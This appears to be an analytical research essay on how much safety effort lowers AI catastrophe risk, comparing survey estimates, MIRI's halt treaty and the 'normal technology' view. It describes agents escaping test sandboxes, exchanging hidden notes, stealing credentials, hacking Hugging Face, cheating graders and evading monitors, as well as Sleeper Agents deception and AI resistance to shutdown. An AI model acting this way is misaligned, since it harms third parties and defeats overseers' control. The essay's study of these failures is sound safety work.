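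The comments show that respondents imagined different scenarios. One put the risk from too little technical research at 20% and the risk from AI not doing what people intended at 90%, because they saw enough research as necessary but far from sufficient. Another, who answered 15% and 30%, imagined researchers handing a blueprint to some other group that may or may not follow it. If the researchers built the AI themselves, this person would have raised the first figure to 30%. A third answered 10% and 5%, reasoning that a massive research effort might also fix coordination failures that have nothing to do with misaligned AI. And one pointed out that a world with a tremendous effort on technical safety would probably also do far more about governance, and didn't know how to account for that. Bensinger had tried to separate the effect of the extra effort from other differences in a world that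 would make it, by asking people to keep everything else the same.

Ten thousand people working for 200 years is two million researcher-years. Even if the answers are right about what that would achieve, they don't show how the risk would change as the work accumulated. It could fall steeply in the first few thousand researcher-years and then level off, or it could hardly move until near the end. The answers would be the same in both cases, but a modest increase in today's funding would do much good only in the first.

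The averages also depend heavily on who answered. The five respondents who gave MIRI as their affiliation put the risk from AI not doing what people intended at 66% or higher, while the six from OpenAI put it at 30% or lower. A commenter on Bensinger's survey was surprised that its results ranked roughly fourth highest among about fifteen earlier estimates.

### The 2026 survey

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how likely they thought human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

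The median of 25% isn't an estimate of the risk from misaligned AI alone. One respondent was thinking largely of nuclear war. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if AIs were in charge but human preferences still had a major influence on it. The organisers also didn't ask how the risk would change with more or less effort, so the median doesn't show how strongly the risk depends on effort.

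Respondents did rate, on a scale from −2 to +2, whether people working on these risks should move resources towards or away from particular problems. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, a slight lean towards spending less, though respondents who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Only 15% included technical safety research among the fields that most deserved significantly more resources, while policy work and advocacy ranked near the top. These answers can't be used to estimate how much more spending would reduce the risk, because they don't necessarily reflect a belief that safety research has reached diminishing returns. As a commenter pointed out about the wording, some respondents may have assumed a fixed total, so that more for one problem meant less for another, and may have thought that other problems were more neglected.

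The same commenter complained about who had been invited. He thought the organisers had selected people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by leading members of the same circle, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. In his view, this circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. One of the organisers replied that an event about existential risk naturally attracts people who worry about it. They also doubted that the essays had much effect, since attendees' votes soon decided which ones got the most attention, and many people had probably answered before reading them. This is a fair response about the essays, but it leaves the complaint about invitations mostly unanswered. Another commenter listed five groups whose views differ from those of the organisers' circle, and an attendee thought about half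 of them had been decently represented.

A survey about the whole response curve would be more useful. Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, wrote that his team was attempting one on how the chance of solving alignment depends on years of lead time. He thinks success becomes substantially more likely as lead time increases from nothing to years or decades. His team wanted to ask the people whose judgement on this they respect most, which might produce more careful answers but could also select people who already agree with them.

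### The estimates side by side

The table collects these figures. Where there are two, the one for less or worse effort comes first.

| Source | Event | Condition | Risk | New risk ÷ old risk | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover by AIs that humans build | No effort, then expected effort | 50% to 15% | 0.30 | 5.7 |
| Christiano, 2023 | Any AI takeover | No policy effort, then realistic efforts | 50% to 22% | 0.44 | 3.5 |
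| Christiano, 2023 | Any AI takeover | No effort ever, then expected effort | 80–90% to 22% | 0.24–0.28 | 14–32 |
| Christiano's critic, 2023 | Extinction, takeover or disempowerment | Measures turn out to be insufficient | 95% or more | – | – |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI is scheming at handover | Default, then 5% budget with usual spending | 40% to 25% | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI is scheming at handover | Default, then 5% budget spent well | 40% to 15% | 0.38 | 3.8 |
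| Greenblatt, 2025 | Failure up to and including handover | 5% budget with usual spending, then spent well | 70% to 25% | 0.36 | 7.0 |
| Shlegeris, 2023 | AI takeover | Powerful AI within ten years, developers follow his plan | 10–20% | – | – |
| Shlegeris, 2023 | AI takeover | Less coordination, then much more (a goal) | 10% to 1% | 0.10 | 11 |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | None stated | 35% | – | – |
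| Bensinger's survey, 2021 (medians) | Drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what people intended | Actual research, then a huge research effort | 30% to about 10% (inferred) | 0.33 | 3.9 |
| Summit survey, 2026 (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | None stated | 25% | – | – |

The last two columns look more precise than they are. Christiano warned readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. The rows also can't be averaged, because they describe different outcomes. Scheming is one possible step towards takeover, and even without a takeover, the future can be drastically worse than it might have been.

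Still, in every pair the additional or better effort removes more than a third of the risk, and usually more than half. None of these people resembles the imaginary forecaster Ben, who expected even a great effort to change little. This evidence is weaker because people like Ben are less likely to appear in the table. Someone who thinks safety work achieves very little has less reason to make a career of it, or to work out separate figures for different levels of effort. Critics usually object that such estimates overrepresent the people who worry most about AI, but they probably also overrepresent people who think safety work is effective.

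### How far to trust the numbers

Several of the estimates aren't independent. Shlegeris and Greenblatt work together and develop many of their ideas in conversation. Another researcher responded to Christiano's probabilities with a set that put takeover at 24% and left a 33% chance that the future wouldn't fit any of the categories. This researcher noticed how close many of the figures were, and guessed that the similarity mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject. People outside these circles give estimates that vary far more. In a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-range questions), the middle 90% of nonzero estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. A few people answered zero.

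The numbers are also unstable. Christiano said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. One of Bensinger's respondents said that a change of mood could easily shift their figures of 68% and 63% by tens of percentage points. Such swings are as large as most of the effects in the table. A comparison is probably more reliable when someone gives both figures at the same time, as Christiano did, because a gloomy mood would tend to raise both. This doesn't apply to Shlegeris's figures, which date from 2023 and 2026.

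These forecasts have no track record, because nobody can yet check a probability of takeover, and a single outcome would be weak evidence about whether 15% or 50% had been the better estimate. Conditional estimates are even harder to test, because the world will make only one level of effort and the estimate for the other can never be checked. Bensinger did make one prediction that he could check, which was that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In his survey, about 58% of the researchers from those organisations did so on a very similar question. The opinions of his own colleagues should be much easier to predict than the effect of a research programme on humanity's future.

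People who use these numbers can reply that decisions require some estimate, and that refusing to state one only hides it. Christiano gives his percentages to communicate what he believes and doesn't claim to have a calibrated model. One of Bensinger's respondents, who gave ranges as wide as 10% to 90%, thought probabilities were critical for some decisions about which problems to work on but unhelpful for the people trying to solve this one, and that seems about right.

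Even very rough figures are enough for some decisions. Even if Christiano has overestimated the value of effort tenfold, the effort he expects still removes 3.5 percentage points of takeover risk, which would justify a great deal of spending. But the table would give almost no help to a funder choosing between hiring a hundred more safety researchers and campaigning for a treaty, because nobody in it has estimated the effect of either.

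## The view that only a halt would help

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favors campaigning for a treaty over doing more safety research. It wants a halt, meaning an enforced international stop to the development of more capable general AI. After two decades of work on the technical problem, it announced in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on.

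MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with something like today's methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% if governments don't adopt an aggressive policy response soon. They don't give a figure for a world that halts, so their estimate doesn't show how much they think a halt would reduce the risk. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. The two figures don't conflict, because the second also covers futures in which governments act or superintelligence takes longer than ten years.

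MIRI's researchers expect that it is possible in principle to build a superintelligence that does what people intend, but they consider this a long-term hope. Their position is close to that of the imaginary forecaster Erik, who thought alignment could be solved but expected it to take much longer than a race would allow.

### The first system that could win

Soares explained the core of the argument in the Exame interview *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). Today's AIs are safe, he said, because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Researchers can therefore learn from failures and try again, as in most engineering. At some point a system will be capable enough to succeed. If its aims are wrong, nobody will be able to learn from the mistake, so people have to align that system on what MIRI calls the "first critical try".

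*The Problem* gives several reasons to doubt that success with weaker systems is good evidence of success with a superintelligence. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour in the situations that come up during training. Natural selection, for example, favoured humans who reproduced, and they evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. A superintelligence would have far more options than any system its developers had studied, so its aims would have more chances to conflict with theirs.

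Tests also become less informative as AIs get better at recognising them. In the "Sleeper Agents" experiments of January 2024, Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model hid them in evaluations and reasoned about when to lie. It reasoned badly, and MIRI worries that observers who see clumsy deception will conclude that deception isn't a threat. If developers reject models with suspicious thoughts, they may end up selecting the models that hide such thoughts best.

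Correcting an AI also gets harder as it becomes more capable. An AI with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it if people shut the AI down or change its goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to stop them. Soares has called the worst version of this a "sharp left turn", described in a forum post as the moment when an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to many new fields but its alignment doesn't. This breaks safety properties that had held until then.

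People disagree about how abruptly safety methods would stop working, though nobody disputes that a successful takeover would be impossible to correct. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers haven't solved even much easier problems than aligning superintelligence. Users can still get leading models to produce things that their developers tried to rule out, and the models still cheat on tasks and lie to users. This is decent evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they would fail abruptly, since these failures appeared in systems too weak to do much harm, where researchers can study them.

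### Where extra money would go

MIRI argues that if the world spent far more on alignment, most of the money would go to the wrong problems. Researchers can run experiments on current models and show funders the results, but they can't do that with a problem that appears only in systems nobody has built. In his forum post, Soares reviews a range of research proposals to explain why he thinks the field neglects the hardest part of alignment. He told Exame that company safety teams are like alchemists installing extractor fans in the laboratory, which helps but doesn't make the potion of immortality work.

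*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an earlier forum post, makes much the same complaint, that many researchers work on techniques that will predictably fail on superhuman systems. It nevertheless concludes that the problem is solvable and that people can do real science on it as models improve. The complaint about misdirected money therefore supports redirecting the money just as well as it supports a halt. Greenblatt's figures also suggest that how a company spends its safety budget makes a large difference.

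The case for a halt also depends on the claim that nobody knows what the better research would be. Writing for MIRI's technical governance team, Barnett and Scher (2025) make this claim in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known problems with confidence, and they expect more problems that nobody has found yet.

If this view is right, more spending would barely reduce the risk. For example, if multiplying the present alignment budget by ten lowered the risk from 95% to 90%, the elasticity of risk with respect to spending would be about −0.02. An enforced halt could lower the same risk by tens of percentage points, because people would not build the dangerous system until they knew how to do so safely. Delay is also a kind of effort, so on this view risk does respond to effort, but barely to any kind other than delay.

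Supporters of a halt disagree about whether a partial delay would help. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that simply slowing down "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, though it might not be enough. Miotti's claim is hard to defend as stated, because even if nobody learned anything about alignment during a slowdown, governments would have longer to adopt the prohibition he wants.

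### Four scenarios and what they need

Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The ratings in the table are theirs. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What has to go right | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI projects, use them in time, and keep the halt in force until they understand how to proceed | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
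| US National Project | The US stays ahead, aligns superintelligence in a hurry, and uses it to control AI development elsewhere without a war or a power grab at home | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies align their systems while competing, and something stops everyone else's systems from doing great harm | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival countries can detect and wreck each other's dangerous projects before either gains a decisive advantage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

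The US National Project has the longest list of requirements. Barnett and Scher describe seven ways it could fail, including misalignment. China might overtake the US, or terrorists might get hold of the technology. Russia might threaten nuclear war to prevent an intelligence explosion. The project might succeed technically but produce a superintelligence that can't overcome nuclear deterrence, in which case the US would have taken the risk without getting the dominance it wanted. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, the project could still get it wrong by rushing.

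Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies run AI development and governments mostly help with security. Barnett and Scher can imagine three ways it could end well. A company's AI might give the US enough power to impose controls on everyone. Defensive technology might outpace every new weapon, though they doubt this, especially for biological weapons. Or the US and China might agree to monitor each other's projects while both continue to build more capable AI. All three depend on alignment being fairly easy. The third resembles a controlled takeoff, and they object that no agreement can currently ban misaligned AI while permitting progress, because scientists can't reliably tell which AI is misaligned.

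In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, countries hold back AI development by threatening one another's projects with cyberattacks or, at worst, the destruction of data centres. Each project has to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, yet open enough for a rival government to monitor it and interfere. The threats may stop working once dangerous training no longer needs huge, visible clusters of chips. Even if two countries stopped fearing each other, they might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

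To make a halt possible, Barnett and Scher mainly ask governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI work worldwide. Governments could build it before deciding whether to use it. A halt might then start with an emergency, continue as a pause of months or years, and become a moratorium lasting decades. Barnett and Scher say the hardest part is getting key decision makers to agree.

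The ratings somewhat favor a halt, because the low risk in the first row assumes that countries have managed to introduce and enforce one. The difficulty of doing so appears only in a separate list of drawbacks. A better argument for the same ranking, from *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, is that a halt seems to depend on the fewest conditions. Its author finds eight in Google's safety plan of April 2025, including that an AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat. But the author notes that the number of conditions matters less than the chance of meeting them all. A plan with seven independent conditions, each 90% likely to hold, has a 48% chance of working, while a plan with a single condition that is 10% likely to hold has a 10% chance.

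### The proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to impose the halt. The US and China would lead a coalition, sit on its governing council, and try to bring in nearly every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

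The main limit applies to training, which they measure in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times as much as the treaty would allow. Existing models could stay in use, and the treaty would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

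The proposal would also ban research on better general AI methods, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban too, but they think a limit on computing power would fail without it. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a cluster of 16 chips could do what took almost 3,900 chips at the start. Some advances also come in jumps, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which equalled about two years of ordinary progress.

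Compliance depends first on knowing where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, informers and surprise inspections, and officials would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. At first inspectors would need constant physical access, because nobody has yet built reliable devices for checking remotely what a chip is doing.

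Research is harder to inspect than chips. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing banned research. The coalition would respond to open violations and to countries outside the treaty with export controls and sanctions, and could then escalate.

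Development could resume once it was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the exact test open, but suggest that it might require an alignment field with years of successful results, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. They also say the proposal suits present conditions but may not suit later ones. Once someone has trained an AI that can automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is considerably more invasive.

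### Where the dispute is about the response curve

Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, has debated these questions online with a defender of a halt. Both think that things go badly by default, want countries to control AI chips, and expect people to build superintelligence eventually.

They disagree first about using AIs short of superintelligence to do safety research. Under a controlled takeoff, developers keep going until they have the most powerful AIs they can confidently control, then put them to work on alignment. Supporters of a halt tend to think that an AI able to do the hard parts would already be too dangerous to trust. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that better ones carry more of the risk the research is meant to remove. They accept that the approach might work if developers were much more careful than they are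 today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Larsen doesn't sound very confident about it either. He thinks people could plausibly control even moderately superhuman AIs, particularly in limited fields, and get crucial work out of them, but he doesn't claim that control will probably be enough. He adds that Plan A can fall back on enhancing human intelligence if the AIs turn out not to help.

The next disagreement is about whether present methods are doomed. A commenter under *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests letting P(x, y, t) be the probability that people, helped by trusted AIs of capability x, can align new AIs of capability y in time t. Getting to superintelligence takes a chain of such steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of their probabilities, so ten steps at 99% each give about 90%, and ten at 90% give about 35%. A controlled takeoff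 is meant to raise every P by making the steps small and allowing a long time for each. In these terms, MIRI's argument about the first critical try is that P would stay low at the step where an AI first becomes able to take over, however much time the deal provided.

Larsen replies that this view requires a very strong form of the belief that "current plans are doomed". To give up on Plan A, one would have to believe that the chance of success hardly rises as lead time grows from nothing to decades, but he expects it to rise substantially.

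Larsen is right that no weaker view would make Plan A close to worthless. But someone can prefer a halt to Plan A on much milder grounds. Suppose the risk is 80% in a race, 40% in a controlled takeoff and 20% under a halt that lasts until alignment is solved. Someone with these estimates accepts that a controlled takeoff would halve the risk, but may still have reason to prefer the halt. If a failed halt leads back to the race, and the controlled takeoff is certain to hold, the halt is the better choice if its chance of lasting is more than two-thirds. Larsen's reply is effective against the view that time on its own is useless, but much less so against the view that a halt would simply be safer.

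The two also argue about whether a halt would have an exit plan. Critics say MIRI's treaty has none. The defender answers that the treaty's governing body can change the rules when developers produce credible safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and that it makes little sense to settle the details now because people will know more later. Larsen points out that once this body starts approving new development, the world is more or less back in Plan A. He would accept safety cases that rest on control, but MIRI's researchers probably would not. He also thinks the treaty would substantially slow safety research on current kinds of AI, which he considers a major drawback.

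This last objection is strong if that research is useful. A halt would give researchers more time but deny them the more capable models that Larsen would like to study and use. If MIRI is right about the research, that loss is small. Barnett and Scher leave some room for compromise, since they would allow trustworthy AIs to help during a moratorium and raise the possibility of a single, closely monitored international project.

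### Where it is about politics

Larsen's main worry about a thirty-year halt is that it wouldn't last, because such agreements often broke down in war games that he and his colleagues ran. This worry is unrelated to how hard alignment is, so two people with the same response curve could choose differently because one of them expects a halt to collapse after eight years.

They also discussed whether a halt is harder politically than Plan A. The defender thinks a government that had carried out all of Plan A would need only two or three more steps to reach a shutdown. Larsen suspects a shutdown is a bit harder, but isn't sure, because it might appeal more to people who dislike technology, whereas Plan A has AIs taking over much of the economy. Miotti points to a bill to prohibit superintelligence that Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced in September 2026, and to similar legislation that Senator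 Sanders and Representative Casar announced in the US. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that under certain conditions a moratorium is in a state's own interest, contrary to the usual objection that each country would gain by cheating.

Some people agree with MIRI about what to do next without accepting its whole argument. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly supports building an off switch but somewhat disagrees with a long halt. These views are consistent, because a government that isn't sure how hard alignment will be has good reason to want the ability to stop, even if it hopes to avoid a halt lasting decades.

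## The view that the risk is low or will be managed anyway

Some people expect extra safety work to achieve little because, unlike supporters of a halt, they aren't very worried. Some of them think a catastrophe from misaligned AI is unlikely even if no one works to prevent it. Others think it would be likely if people ignored the problem, but they expect companies and governments to deal with the dangers as they appear.

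Different evidence counts against the belief that the risk is low and the belief that people will respond in time. If the risk starts at 0.1%, even a programme that removes nine-tenths of it lowers it by only 0.09 percentage points, and company behaviour hardly matters. The second belief depends almost entirely on how companies and governments behave, and in 2026 several AI companies had real failures that called for a response.

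### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out a well-known version of the unworried view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they don't think capability leads to power by itself. In their view, an AI gets power when people give it access and responsibility, and people can withhold both. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable AIs will become powerful, so they try to give them the right aims, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AIs from becoming that powerful.

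Much of their confidence comes from how organisations adopt technology, trusting a system with important tasks only after it has done well on unimportant ones. In their example, someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they give it important tasks. Engineers can also limit an AI without checking its every action, by monitoring and auditing it, giving it access only to what its task requires, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses some threshold.

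An AI that hides its aims could pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine the inside of a system, and better AI helps them detect deception. This argument is persuasive if the AI isn't much more capable than the people checking it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it won't be, as long as those people have AI help. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both their doubts about superintelligence and their claim that control is enough without alignment. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, objects to their inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually.

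Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They don't give a probability of catastrophe. They compare the risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements then settled whether it was on course to hit. A risk can be speculative in this sense but large. If a risk is equally likely to be zero or 40%, anyone who has to decide before the research is finished faces a 20% risk. The essay therefore gives less support to a low estimate than its reputation suggests.

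In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to produce most of the safety effort without a special push, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They want regulation to fill the gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads on safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. They concede that social media went differently, because harms were hard to trace to the product and regulators were slow. On preparation for catastrophic risks, Narayanan wrote in his slides for a talk of the same name, "We have work to do but we're on track." In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he called existential threats a valid thing to worry about, but thought that bottlenecks would spread AI's effects over decades.

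### Whether AI is easy to control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope came closer to arguing that the risk itself is low. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes quotes them in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, as calling this "a tail risk worth considering" but not the world's dominant source of risk. They argue that AIs are easier to control than people because developers can choose what an AI learns from, adjust every connection in its network, and test it as often as they like, while parents and employers can influence a person only from outside.

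Byrnes is much more pessimistic. A commenter under his reply was very optimistic about AIs not much smarter than the smartest people, but couldn't tell whether the essay was only about those or about AIs much smarter than any human. Another commenter thought that optimism about human-level AIs should carry over considerably to smarter ones. How far it carries over is also the main uncertainty in Plan A, where people use one generation of AIs to align the next.

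MIRI's point that different aims can earn the same reward applies here too. A model that learns from a thumbs-up button might aim to please people or just to get the button pressed, and the difference would show only when it found a way to get the button pressed without pleasing anyone.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got round their restrictions without any human telling them to, which weakens one argument from the 2023 debate. Critics had pointed to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, as evidence that AIs are hard to control. A defender answered that humans are still in control of the model because a human has to carry out the jailbreak.

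### Superforecasters and their critics

The best-known low estimates come from superforecasters. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for an eight-week "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree try to find out why. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows each group's median estimates from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

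| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

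Both groups expected powerful AI this century and were fairly close on whether it would eventually do severe harm, but they disagreed much more about when. Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best asked whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, the answer would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between them.

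Expected social responses explain part of the gap, but nobody knows how much. Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of disagreement:

- how soon AIs will far exceed humans at everything relevant;
- how often AIs will develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the dangers.

They don't say how much of the gap each one accounts for, so the 0.12% is hard to interpret. One sceptic might reach it by thinking that AI is almost never dangerous. Another might put the risk at 12% if society fails to respond in time, but think there is a 99% chance that it will, which also gives 0.12%. If the second sceptic lowered that 99% to 90%, their estimate would rise tenfold, to 1.2%. The sceptics' figure is therefore poor evidence that the risk is low regardless of how much effort society makes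 to reduce it.

A commenter on the study thought the superforecasters' refusal to move even to 1 or 2% was an extremely strong sign that the arguments for a high risk aren't good enough. It is some evidence of that, since the sceptics spent a lot of time on the question and had less personal stake in the answer. But their track record comes from forecasts over much shorter periods, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so neither group's median represents a wider population.

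Even the sceptics' estimate of the risk would justify some spending. Halving that risk would remove only 0.06 percentage points, but if the catastrophe is the death of all eight billion people, that is nearly five million fewer expected deaths. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar mixture of doubt and concern among 111 AI researchers and engineers, about a tenth of those he invited. In his survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The least concerned were the least familiar with the vocabulary of AI safety. Field suggests better explanations would help, though people who find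 a risk implausible have less reason to learn its terminology.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, a very difficult test of hacking ability. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. But they could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had discovered in May that they could use the service to leave one another notes and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. When heavy agent activity crashed the service on 4 July, the people who handled the crash didn't know how significant the notes were, so they closed some holes, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By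 8 July agents had internet access again and a new message board.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these looked for help at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent collected 14 sets of publicly exposed user credentials. From 11 July, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, then spread through its systems over the next two days. Most of these agents had already got the correct answers by cheating. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found the answers, so the break-in gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

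Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, after agents had taken administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI's investigators connected the two events the next day.

Many security specialists thought the company had neglected basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers saw the incident as a failure of alignment. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm find little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though they agree that software without volition can do terrible damage. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers the incident a significant loss of control and warns that such events could easily happen in financial markets, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

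OpenAI's figures suggest that measures requiring fairly little effort would have made a large difference. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI's current monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company had already invested in such monitoring but didn't run it on these tests. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own safeguards, and its engineers had used hindsight to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Still, they suggest that this kind of failure is fairly easy to reduce, though the unused monitoring is a reason to doubt that companies will make the effort.

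Narayanan and Kapoor drew a similar lesson in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, and admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This second admission seems more damaging to their original argument, which relied on developers testing systems before trusting them, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test.

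They now say that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest enough in it, and they expect an extra dollar to do more for control than for alignment. They are cautiously optimistic that this will happen. But they call it an open question whether the public reaction will change how companies behave, and treat the answer as a test of their view.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

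OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company also moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

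OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. Automatic alerts now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, the people on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

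These changes didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Before training resumed, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its new offline environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that their findings included new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

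On 22 October the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

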